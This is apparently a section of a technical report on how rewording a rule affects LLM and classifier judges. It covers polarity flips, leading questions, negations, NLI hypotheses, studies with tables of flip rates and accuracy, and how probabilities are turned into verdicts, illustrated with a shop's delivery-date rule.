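They also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.31, while the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.637. The judges had the most trouble with "partial", and most marked a partly satisfied constraint "yes" more often than "partial". Wen and colleagues tell their judges that a response follows a constraint only if the response satisfies every part of it, and a shop with a strict rule would want the same instruction.

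### Changing the layout and keeping the sentence

None of those scores measures how the same judge would respond to the same requirement in another form. A related experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much a verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the sentence. They kept every constraint as a question but reordered the list of constraints, formatted it differently, or moved the sections of the prompt around.

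These changes should make no difference, but they altered between 2.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 10.5% (Llama 3.2 3B) of verdicts. When the judges ran five times on an identical prompt with the usual randomness in their output, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning gave inconsistent answers on 2.9% of constraints and Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%. A developer who tried a question once and a statement once would see some verdicts change even if the wording had no effect.

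Most of the changes in correctness cancel out. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, rearranging the prompt changed whether the verdict was right in 7.1% of cases. About 64% of those went from right to wrong and 36% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.071 × (0.64 − 0.36), or two percentage points. The same calculation for the other ten set-ups gives a gain or loss of about one point at most. These figures average over the three kinds of prompt change, so one kind alone could have had a larger effect.

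Cattan and colleagues saw accuracy drop by 3.3 to 6.3 points when Gemma 2 judged statements instead of questions with answers. That is larger than the average effect of any prompt rearrangement in *MCJudgeBench*, so it probably reflects more than chance. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies measured accuracy differently, and rewriting errors may also have contributed to the drop.

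Letting the judge reason can matter more than the prompt's layout. Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it. Wen and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well a judge's verdicts ranked several responses to the same instruction. Turning off reasoning lowered GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.284, while taking the majority verdict of five runs raised it to 0.484. If a question prompt lets the judge explain its answer and an entailment prompt requires a single label, the question may score higher for that reason alone.

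### Changing the labels and keeping the criterion

Answer labels are harder to hold constant, because "yes" fits a question and "met" fits a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch show how much the answer format can matter when the criterion stays the same. They tested two typed decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on criteria that human raters had scored on a scale. Each model judged the criteria in two ways:

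- With "Choice", the model gives a probability to each level and the most probable level wins.
- With "Score", the verdict is the expected level, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Choice and Score can return different ratings from the same probabilities. Suppose a judge rates a reply's politeness from 1 to 3 and gives the levels probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Choice returns 1, the most probable level. The expected level is 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.95, so Score returns 2.

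The table shows how often each model matched the human rating exactly on four of the seven sets of scaled criteria.

| Material | Jev, Choice | Jev, Score | Decider, Choice | Decider, Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turns from dialogues (FED) | 56.2% | 66.7% | 50.1% | 48.0% |
| Replies in topical chats (USR) | 62.0% | 66.2% | 60.6% | 69.4% |
| Replies in persona chats (USR) | 56.4% | 55.0% | 57.8% | 48.9% |
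| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6% | 44.4% | 63.1% | 55.3% |

The answer format changed accuracy by up to ten points, raising it on some material and lowering it on other material. For the Decider, switching to Score gained almost nine points on one set of chat replies and lost almost nine on a very similar set. Part of this comes from abstentions. Choice lets the model say that it can't assess a criterion, Score doesn't, and the accuracy figures exclude abstentions. The format can also affect accuracy more when the judge rates on a scale than when it chooses between "met" and "not met".

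Results from a yes/no question and a hypothesis with three labels could easily differ by several points even if the judge understood both sentences equally well.

### Different judges, same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch's main experiment compared the two decision models with three LLMs from the vendors' cheaper ranges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every judge read the same criterion texts for 5,003 combinations of a response and a criterion, so the differences between judges can't come from the wording of the criteria. On the yes-or-no criteria the judges were close:

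| Judge | Chemistry answers | Health chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |

The LLMs cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models. Giving them all the criteria at once, allowing them more time to reason, or using the vendors' more expensive models changed the numbers but not the overall conclusions.

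The judges also made many of the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the LLMs' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

The models came from different companies and had quite different designs, so they had little in common except the text they were given and whatever they had all absorbed in training. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest one possible cause, that the human raters followed conventions that the criteria didn't state. On six of the seven sets of scaled criteria, Jev and all three LLMs gave lower ratings than people did. If the raters were following unstated conventions, turning each criterion into a question wouldn't help, because the question would leave out the same convention. The developer would need to write the convention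 down. Wen and colleagues do this for length, telling their judges that a response within 10% of a target word count follows the constraint.

On essays by language learners, Jev and the LLMs matched the human rating in only 13% to 30% of cases. With the same criteria, the Decider matched it in 47%, close to the 51% rate at which individual human raters matched their colleagues. A model can evidently learn a convention that isn't in its prompt, probably through training.

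A second judge from another company gives the shop little protection if it receives the same rule in the same words. If it's unclear from the rule whether "by the weekend" counts as a delivery date, both judges may well make the same guess.

### Many questions instead of one

*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BinEval. An LLM turns a description of the task into many small yes/no questions, and another LLM call answers each one independently. The score for a quality such as coherence is the fraction of its questions answered "yes".

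UniEval, one of the methods BinEval is compared with, also asks yes/no questions. According to NotesByLex's *UniEval*, a page of research notes, it asks one question per quality, such as "Is this a coherent summary?", and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The two methods differ in how finely they split the check and in the models they use. UniEval runs on T5, a much older language model, while BinEval's best results come from Claude.

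NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* reports that BinEval with Claude had the best average correlation with human ratings of news summaries, at 0.563. It did especially well on factual consistency, which splits into separate claims. It did worse at judging relevance than G-Eval, which asks GPT-4 for a single score. Relevance depends on the whole summary, and a developer could expect similar trouble with a rule such as "Be friendly".

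Wen and colleagues offer better evidence on splitting, because they tested the same models both ways. The judge either checked each response against a list of separate constraints or decided which of two responses followed the whole instruction better. Checking the list ranked the responses more accurately, as measured by Kendall's tau, for every model in the table.

| Judge | Separate constraints | Whole instruction |
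|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 |

The weaker models gained the most. As in the policy studies, people had prepared the list, correcting an LLM's first draft, and their work accounts for part of the advantage. The constraints were commands and "should" sentences, so splitting helped here even without yes/no questions.

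### Testing the sentence by itself

A developer can use four prompts to test whether a particular judge is affected by the choice of question or statement, separately from the effect of the labels. All four prompts use the same conversations, model settings and polarity, since asking about a breach instead of compliance can also change the verdict.

| | "Yes", "no", "cannot tell" | "Met", "not met", "cannot tell" |
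|---|---|---|
| Question | A | B |
| Statement | C | D |

The usual comparison, A against D, mixes the effect of the sentence with the effect of the labels. With all four accuracies, the developer can calculate each effect separately. The effect of the sentence is the average of A and B minus the average of C and D. The effect of the labels is the average of A and C minus the average of B and D. The prompt should define the labels in the same way each time, so that "no" and "not met" cover the same cases. To test an entailment prompt, the developer can replace the second set of labels with "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction".

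A fifth prompt should repeat A with the sections in a different order. If moving the sections changes accuracy as much as replacing the question with a statement does, there is no good reason to prefer either form.

The test needs more conversations than a developer might expect. Suppose that switching from A to C changes whether the verdict is right in 5% of cases, which is typical of the layout changes in *MCJudgeBench*. With 500 independent checks, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about two points (1.96 × √(0.05 ÷ 500)), so the test could miss a smaller effect. If the assistant breaks the rule in only 15% of the conversations, there are 75 breaches, and the margin on the share of breaches caught is about five points. The shop should add more conversations with breaches, preferably real ones, because the *SEQUOR* results suggest that deliberately written breaches are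 too easy to catch.

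## How wording changes the verdict

Turning a question into a statement is one of many ways to reword a requirement. A developer can also replace words, ask about a breach instead of compliance, or move a condition to another part of the sentence. If these choices affect the verdicts, two teams checking the same conversations against the same rule could report different results.

### Paraphrase, polarity and clause structure

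A paraphrase expresses the same meaning in different words. Changing the polarity means checking that a property is absent instead of present. Changing the clause structure rearranges negations, conditions or exceptions but keeps the meaning. For each kind of change, a flip is a pair of verdicts on the same response that can't both be right, and the flip rate is the share of responses with such a pair.

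| Change | First version | Second version | What counts as a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Did the assistant give a delivery date?" | "Did the assistant name a day for the delivery?" | Different answers |
| Polarity | "Did the assistant give a delivery date?" | "Did the assistant avoid giving a delivery date?" | The same answer twice |
| Clause structure | "If the assistant has not confirmed the order number, it gives no delivery date." | "The assistant gives no delivery date. This does not apply if it has confirmed the order number." | Different verdicts |

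Measuring a flip rate doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts. If the two versions mean the same thing, or exact opposites in a polarity test, every flip contains at least one mistake, so a flip rate of 10% means at least 5% of all verdicts are wrong. A low flip rate is less informative, because a judge that makes the same mistake on both versions doesn't flip.

The wordings also have to match exactly. "By the weekend" might count as a delivery date without naming a day, so the two questions in the first row could have different correct answers.

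### Flips between identical prompts

An LLM judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. If it answers "yes" to a borderline case in 70% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Two different wordings will disagree just as often if the wording has no effect. Only disagreement above this baseline is evidence of a wording effect, so a developer has to run at least one of the prompts twice to measure the baseline.

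Lee and colleagues' repeated runs showed that the baseline varies a lot between models. A flip rate of 10% would clearly indicate a wording effect for their more consistent judges but might be pure noise for the least consistent.

### Asking whether something is present or absent

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested polarity in yes/no questions. They gave 14 LLM judges four tasks:

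- deciding whether an answer is truthful (1,000 examples)
- deciding whether a response gives practical help with a prohibited goal, known as jailbreak detection (300)
- deciding whether a text is toxic (1,000)
- deciding whether a sentence is grammatical (1,000)

Each judge answered one question about the property and one about its absence, such as "is the following TEXT toxic?" and "is the following TEXT non-toxic?" The judges reasoned step by step before each answer. The table shows how often some of the judges gave the same answer to both questions. The last column is the judge's share of "yes" answers minus 50%, in percentage points. A consistent judge answers "yes" exactly once per pair, so its value in that column is zero.

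| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
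| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |

The averages ran from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for the smallest Llama model, which did worse than a coin toss would. Larger models were usually more consistent, but an average can hide a specific failure. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the same answer to both toxicity questions 71% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the 7B version.

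Hwang and colleagues measured repeat noise only for GPT-5-mini. Three runs of identical prompts disagreed in 0.8% of cases, so nearly five points of that model's 5.69% come from changing the question. They set the other judges' randomness to zero where they could.

The inconsistent answers leaned towards "yes" for all four Llama models and towards "no" for all four OpenAI models, while the Qwen models went either way. The lean is half the difference between the share of pairs answered "yes" twice and the share answered "no" twice, so combining it with the size of the inconsistency gives a rough estimate of each share. GPT-5 answered "no" twice in nearly 4% of pairs and "yes" twice in about 1%. Llama 3.3 answered "no" twice in about 2% and "yes" twice in about 7%.

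If GPT-5 also leans toward "no" on the shop's conversations, it will tend to miss breaches when asked "Did the assistant give a delivery date without first confirming the order number?" and to raise false alarms when asked whether the assistant avoided doing so. The shop could choose the wording whose likely mistake does less harm. It would first have to measure the lean on its own conversations, because the task affects it too. After allowing for each judge's overall lean, Hwang and colleagues found extra "yes" answers on the grammar and toxicity tasks and extra "no" answers on the other two.

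Some of the flips probably come from borderline cases. In one jailbreak example, a response suggested stealing from a charity by setting up a fake one. When asked whether the response gave actionable guidance, GPT-5 answered no, because the response was too vague. When asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, GPT-5 also answered no, because a fake charity is a specific tactic. GPT-5 seems to have used a different standard for "actionable" each time, and defining the word in the prompt might have prevented that.

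Inconsistency doesn't show which question gets better answers, and Hwang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for either. The best evidence is still Cisneros-Velarde's finding that judges did better when the question named the forbidden action.

### Leading questions

People often word a question so that it suggests its own answer, as in "The assistant gave a delivery date, right?" Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, compared four ways of rewording yes/no questions: synonyms, antonyms, expressions that seek agreement, and stronger versions of these expressions. Many models answered "yes" more often when the wording sought agreement. Models were particularly weak on antonyms, which fits the polarity results. Some of these tendencies were already present in pretrained models, and the later training that turns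 a model into an assistant didn't fully remove them.

An earlier study by the same group, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025), reports that putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduces the effect. The shop could easily try this, since it needs only a handful of conversations with known verdicts.

A larger experiment shows that different leading expressions have different effects. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) added "right?" or "maybe?" to statements put to 106 models. With the most natural wording, "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of them, by 27.3 points on average. In 35 models, "right?" significantly lowered agreement compared with a neutral question. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" and 14 points more often with "maybe?". So a developer can't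 assume that a leading question pushes every judge towards "yes". These were questions from users seeking advice, so the effects on a judge with a written rule may be smaller.

A developer can check whether a yes/no question is itself producing the "yes" answers by comparing it with a question that names both options. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison by first offering a choice such as "Valid" or "Void" and then turning the first option into a yes/no question. For the shop, the neutral version would ask whether the assistant gave a date or gave no date. If the judge chooses "gave a date" less often than it answers "yes" to the ordinary question, the yes/no form is raising the number of "yes" answers.

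In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) vary both the polarity of a question (whether it is worded positively or negatively) and the leading expressions in it. In one case, a person asks how to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The model must answer "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", as well as versions that name the wrong legal category or stress a misleading detail. Under their strict measure, a case counts only if the model gets every version right, and they report that models with good average accuracy could score close to zero.

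That measure is very demanding, since each case has at least 54 yes/no versions. A model that answered each version correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only 34% of cases. The strict score is useful for finding out whether any wording can make a judge answer incorrectly, but it greatly overstates the risk for a team that uses one fixed wording.

### Negations, conditions and exceptions

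Written rules are full of "unless" and "except", and Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested how well judges cope with them. They wrote 12 criteria for the helper in emotional-support conversations, each with four clause structures. For the shop's rule, with the exception for business customers, the four versions would be:

- Affirmative: "The assistant confirms the order number before giving a delivery date."
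- Negated: "The assistant does not give a delivery date without having confirmed the order number."
- Conditional: "If the customer is not a business customer, the assistant confirms the order number before giving a delivery date."
- Exception: "The assistant confirms the order number before giving a delivery date. This does not apply to business customers."

The first two versions are meant to be equivalent, and so are the last two. The two negatives in the negated version cancel out, so the verdict should stay the same, unlike in Hwang and colleagues' test. Each criterion existed in Korean and English, which made 96 items in all. Each item is a criterion statement that the judge marked "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

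Six inexpensive models judged 60 real dialogues translated into Korean and 144 short constructed cases. On average, a judge gave different verdicts to the affirmative and negated versions of the same criterion in 12.1% of cases when the criteria were in English and 14.1% when they were in Korean. For the conditional and exception versions, the rates were 11.0% in English and 14.9% in Korean.

The next table covers only the constructed cases and pools the two kinds of pair. The last column shows Fleiss' kappa for three runs of the same prompt. A kappa of 1 means the verdicts always agree.

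| Judge | Flips, English criteria | Flips, Korean criteria | Agreement between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.6% | 3.8% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.2% | 11.5% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.1% | 15.6% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 14.6% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.7% | 24.3% | 0.74 |

Han and Kim don't report how often the repeats disagreed, so readers can't subtract that noise from the flip rates. If we assume that two unrelated verdicts would match half the time, GPT-5.4 nano's kappa of 0.74 implies that roughly 13% of its repeated verdicts differ. That is more than its flip rate in English and about half its flip rate in Korean. For Claude Haiku the estimate is about 5%, well below both of its flip rates. The English figures for the least stable judge are therefore weak evidence of a wording effect, while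 several of the Korean figures are much stronger evidence.

Some of the flips may also be harmless. If the shop's assistant never gives a date, a judge could reasonably mark the affirmative version "not applicable", because nothing had to be confirmed, and the negated version "met", because the assistant did nothing wrong. Several of Han and Kim's criteria have this form, including one that requires a question about the client's situation before the first piece of advice. Their flip rates include changes from "met" to "not applicable", although a reply could go out with either verdict.

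A model can read a conversation correctly and still apply a negated criterion backwards. One criterion requires the counsellor to summarise the conversation in the final turn, and its negated version says that the counsellor doesn't finish that turn without summarising. In one case where the counsellor did give a summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the affirmative version "met" in English and Korean, and the negated version "met" in English. For the negated version in Korean, it wrote that the counsellor had summarised the conversation but marked the criterion "violated", so anyone who checked only the explanation would have missed the mistake.

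Judges also disagreed with each other more when the sentence was complex. With English criteria and constructed cases, agreement between models from different companies, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 for affirmative items, 0.78 for negated ones and 0.73 for both conditional and exception items. With Korean criteria, it fell from 0.83 for affirmative items to 0.51 for negated ones. Adding examples to the prompt raised agreement on negated items in both languages, but it remained lower in Korean.

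Claude drafted all the items and constructed cases, and two of the six judges are Claude models, so Claude Sonnet's low flip rate might be partly due to familiar phrasing. The study has no human verdicts, so it can't show that affirmative criteria get more accurate verdicts, only that judges agree more about them.

These results are another reason for the shop to use a hypothesis that describes the breach. "The assistant did not give a delivery date without first confirming the order number" has the same double negative as the negated criteria, while the breach version has only one negative. Han and Kim didn't test breach statements, so the shop should try both versions on some of its own conversations before choosing.

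### Restating a rule for a typed decision model

A typed decision model writes no text, so a change in its answer can't come from software misreading what it wrote. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on computer-generated support tickets and emails. The program that wrote each item also computed the right answer from a stated rule, so the study could measure accuracy as well as changes in the answer.

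The hardest question was what priority, from 0 to 4, a ticket should get. The rule starts with an urgency of 0, 1 or 2, adds one if the customer is angry, adds one for a gold or enterprise customer, and caps the total at 4. For example, a request from an angry enterprise customer to put a new email address on the account has an urgency of 1, so its priority is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The researchers fixed one standard wording of the question and five paraphrases in advance. The table gives results for some of the typed models on 500 tickets, and for two ordinary LLMs that could answer only with the letter of an option.

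| Model | Lowest accuracy | Median | Highest accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 70.8% | 87.4% | 94.6% | 20.9% |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 47.6% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 34.2% |
| Kev, 4 billion | 38.2% | 44.6% | 52.8% | 29.2% |
| Laya, English version | 22.0% | 34.3% | 37.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (LLM) | 64.0% | 67.0% | 71.0% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B (LLM) | 33.2% | 52.1% | 58.4% | Not reported |

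Restating the rule moved Jev's accuracy by 24 points, the widest range of any typed model, yet its flip rate was the lowest of the typed models in the table. Laya changed its answer more often, but it was wrong so often that many changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect accuracy. The typed interface doesn't explain Jev's wide range, since Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy moved by 25 points and Gemma's by only seven.

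Part of the change may come from lost detail. The standard wording explains each urgency level at length, for example by saying that level 0 requires no change to any order or account. One paraphrase shortens this to "only a question or feedback". A model that does worse with the shorter version may lack information that a person new to the task could also need.

Jev was far steadier on simpler questions. Rewording flipped its answer on 0.3% of tickets when the question was whether the customer was angry, and on 0.2% of emails when it was whether the email was phishing. Wording mattered most when the question contained a rule with several steps. Splitting the priority rule into separate checks and adding up the answers in code would leave less for the model to work out, though Sharma and colleagues didn't test that on priority. They don't report how often answers flipped when the request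 stayed the same, but a check of 200 items found no drift in Jev's answers.

They also tested polarity, using the original question about anger and two versions about its absence. The explicit version was "Is the customer calm, i.e. NOT expressing anger or hostility?" and the paraphrased one was "Is the tone of this message free of anger?"

| Model | Original | Explicit negation | Paraphrased negation |
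|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kev, 9 billion | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Kev, 4 billion | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 99% | 91% | 52% |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 90% | 28% | 10% |
| Laya, English version | 84% | 19% | 12% |

Laya scored close to 16% on the negated question, which is what a model that is right 84% of the time would score if it ignored the negation. Its probabilities were just as contradictory as its answers. A developer who reworded a check from "angry" to "calm" would get mostly wrong verdicts from Laya, with no error message.

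Jev made no errors on anger but had trouble with one rewording of the phishing question. Its accuracy was 99% on the original and on an explicit negation, but 76% on "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" That question isn't the exact opposite of the original, since a cautious judge might consider an email legitimate but hesitate to call it safe. The drop may therefore reflect a stricter standard as well as trouble with negation.

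### Hypotheses that give away the answer

NLI classifiers have a wording problem that comes from their training data. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 study by Poliak and colleagues, which found that models trained only on hypotheses could learn patterns that predict the labels in a range of NLI datasets. These models never see the premise, so they must be using cues in the hypothesis.

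Bowman and colleagues' crowd workers could easily write a contradiction by saying that nobody was there or that the people were asleep. If many workers do this, a classifier trained on their sentences can learn to associate "nobody" and "asleep" with contradiction. It might then label the shop's hypothesis "The assistant gave no delivery date" a contradiction partly because of the word "no", whatever the assistant wrote. Testing the hypothesis with an empty premise would help reveal this, because the correct label is then neutral.

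Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a similar test on criteria written for LLM judges. They had an LLM, Qwen 2.5 7B, judge whether responses met criteria for medical conversations and research questions, then used a small classifier to predict the verdicts from the criteria alone. The predictions were better than chance, with some scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This could happen even if the judge were unbiased, because responses fail some requirements more often than others. For example, a criterion that requires an exact drug dose is harder to meet than one that requires a polite greeting.

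Word overlap can mislead classifiers in requirement checks, as it did in summary checking. Suppose a customer writes, "Has the assistant confirmed the order number?" and gets no reply. The hypothesis "The assistant confirmed the order number" shares nearly all its words with that message, yet nothing in the conversation supports it. Replacing "confirmed" with "verified" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap, and that alone might change the label.

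The template, the fixed sentence into which a developer inserts a label or property, can also change the verdict. "The customer is angry" and "This text is about anger" are different hypotheses, because a customer can write a furious message that isn't about anger. Researchers often choose the template that works best and report only that result. McKenna and colleagues, for instance, tried eight promising templates for prompting LLMs and kept the one that scored highest on their development data. This is a sensible way to get the best performance from a model, but readers can't learn from it how often the verdict changes between templates.

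### Hypotheses that a model remembers

McKenna and colleagues found that LLMs are more likely to classify a premise as entailing a hypothesis if they classify the hypothesis as true on its own. The researchers first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, so that the premise almost never entailed the hypothesis.

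"George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". If the premise is changed to "George Bush resided in Texas", it no longer does, but a model that relies on its memory of Bush will still answer "entailment". LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they had called the hypothesis true. A hand check found that 9.6% of the altered premises still entailed the hypothesis by accident, which is too few to explain the difference.

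McKenna and colleagues also found that the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to affirm a false entailment when the premise used rarer words than the hypothesis. Relying on word frequency often gives the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as with "sprint" and "run". But frequency has no logical bearing on entailment, and relying on it could make a hypothesis in everyday words more likely to pass than the same hypothesis in unusual ones.

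These models are several generations old, but McKenna and colleagues saw the same memory effect in GPT-4. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) traces this effect to pretraining, while the cues that hypothesis-only models exploit come from how people built the datasets. Cleaner NLI data would therefore remove those cues but not the memory effect.

The memory effect should rarely matter for the shop's rule about dates, because the private conversation is not in any model's training data. It is a greater risk for a rule such as "Only state what is in our help pages." If the assistant says that parcels sent abroad may incur customs duty, the judge may approve the claim because it is true, even though the help pages never mention it. The developer can test for this by taking a claim that the help pages do support, removing the supporting passage, and checking that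 the verdict changes.

Asking a yes/no question may not keep a model from relying on its memory, since many of McKenna and colleagues' test items already asked "Given [premise P], is it true that [hypothesis H]?" They didn't test whether "Do the help pages say this?" would reduce that reliance.

### Why these figures don't rank the framings

Only Sharma and colleagues' benchmark directly compares a classifier with typed models on the same items. The classifier is bart-large-mnli, an NLI model trained on MultiNLI. The table compares it with Jev and with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Jev's figures are medians over several wordings, while the classifier was tested with only one.

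| Question | NLI classifier | Most common answer | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle the ticket? | 77% | 24% | 100% |
| Is the customer angry? | 29% | 71% | 99.7% |
| What priority is the ticket? | 16% | 34% | 87.4% |
| Is the email phishing? | 51% | 51% | 98.4% |
| What kind of attack is it? | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| How urgent does the email claim to be? | 81% | 30% | 100% |

The wording of the hypotheses accounts for much of the classifier's poor performance. For questions with several options, the template was "This text is about" followed by the option's description. That wording suits sorting tickets by team, where the classifier did fairly well. For priority, the rule was in the question, which the classifier never received, so it could not apply the rule. For yes/no questions, the hypothesis included the question followed by "yes" or "no", a format similar to the one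 that made Chen and colleagues' classifier do worse. With this format, the classifier scored 29% on anger, the same as a system that called every customer angry. "The customer is angry" would have been a fairer hypothesis.

The classifier had only one wording, so its results give no flip rate to compare with Jev's. The other studies don't allow the comparison either, because they measured different things. Hwang and colleagues used questions with two answers and counted identical answers to opposite questions, while Han and Kim used statements with three labels and counted different verdicts on equivalent statements. Comparing their rates therefore can't show whether questions or statements are less sensitive to wording.

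Two of the studies use the same judge and nearly the same measure. In Hwang and colleagues' test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to opposite questions in 16.7% of pairs. Bagaria and colleagues had another LLM reverse the meaning of medical criteria and found that the same judge kept its verdict in 83.2% of cases for one set of responses and 67.8% for another. The difference may not come from using questions instead of written criteria, because the material was very different and a reversed criterion isn't always an exact opposite. For example, a response that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "warns against the drug", so a judge is right to mark both as failures.

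Bagaria and colleagues also tested the judge without changing the criterion, giving it pairs of responses, one written to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The judge gave the expected opposite verdicts for only 37.7% of the pairs. The cause, whether a weak judge or badly written responses, could also explain much of the failure with reversed criteria.

To compare the framings fairly, a developer could extend the earlier test of questions against statements by writing several paraphrases in each form, running every prompt twice, and subtracting each form's repeat rate from its flip rate. With five paraphrases in each form, that takes 20 runs per conversation, or 10,000 for 500 conversations. This is affordable with a typed decision model. Sharma and colleagues made about 150,000 requests to Jev for roughly $5.

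## Probabilities, thresholds and calibration

Many judges return a probability, either alongside a verdict or in place of one. Developers usually turn the probability into a verdict by setting a threshold, for example by passing a reply when the judge gives it more than a 0.5 chance of meeting the rule. The same threshold can mean different things for a yes/no question and a three-label entailment test, because the two produce different kinds of number.

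### From output to score

An NLI classifier gives each of its three labels a probability, and the three add up to 1. Suppose the hypothesis is that the shop's assistant kept the rule about delivery dates, and the classifier returns 0.30 for entailment, 0.60 for neutral and 0.10 for contradiction. The developer can turn these into one score in two simple ways:

- Keep the neutral label: score = P(entailment) = 0.30.
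- Drop the neutral label: score = P(entailment) ÷ (P(entailment) + P(contradiction)) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

With a threshold of 0.5, the reply fails under the first formula and passes under the second. The first score is the probability that the conversation shows the assistant kept the rule. The second is the same probability, assuming the conversation shows whether the assistant kept the rule or broke it, so it can be high even when there is little evidence either way. If the classifier had returned 0.03 for entailment, 0.96 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction, the second score would still be 0.75.

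Moving the threshold doesn't make the formulas agree, because they can rank replies differently. Another reply might get 0.45 for entailment, 0.10 for neutral and 0.45 for contradiction, which scores 0.45 with neutral kept and 0.50 with neutral dropped. It ranks above the first reply under one formula and below it under the other.

When checking a prohibition against a full transcript, with a hypothesis that describes the breach and neutral counting as a pass, the developer should keep the neutral label. The breach then scores 0.30 and the reply passes. Dropping neutral would raise the score to 0.75 and flag the conversation, even though the classifier assigns most of the probability to neutral.

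An LLM that answers a yes/no question has no neutral label, but its next word could be almost anything. The developer adds up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "yes", does the same for "no", and rescales:

P(yes) = yes ÷ (yes + no)

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) apply this formula to the 100 most likely next tokens, ignoring spaces and capitals. If "Yes" and "yes" have a combined probability of 0.48 and the versions of "no" have 0.32, the score is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other words, such as the first word of an explanation of why the question is hard to answer. Rescaling discards this remainder, much as the second entailment formula discards neutral, so the developer should also record the combined probability of yes and no, and distrust scores for which it is low.

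The developer can also ask the LLM to state a probability for each answer. If it gives 0.8 for yes and 0.3 for no, dividing 0.8 by the total of 1.1 gives a probability of 0.73 for yes. Stated probabilities tend to be coarse. Qwen3.8-27B, the LLM that Li and colleagues tested, used only eight values in 960 answers, and 70.1% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 would then give nearly the same verdicts.

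Typed decision models return the probabilities directly, but some also return a "confidence", which is a different number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* lists three formulas used to calculate it. The table applies them to the probabilities 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. In the formulas, k is the number of options.

| Where it appears | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laya's "answer confidence" | Highest probability | 0.60 |
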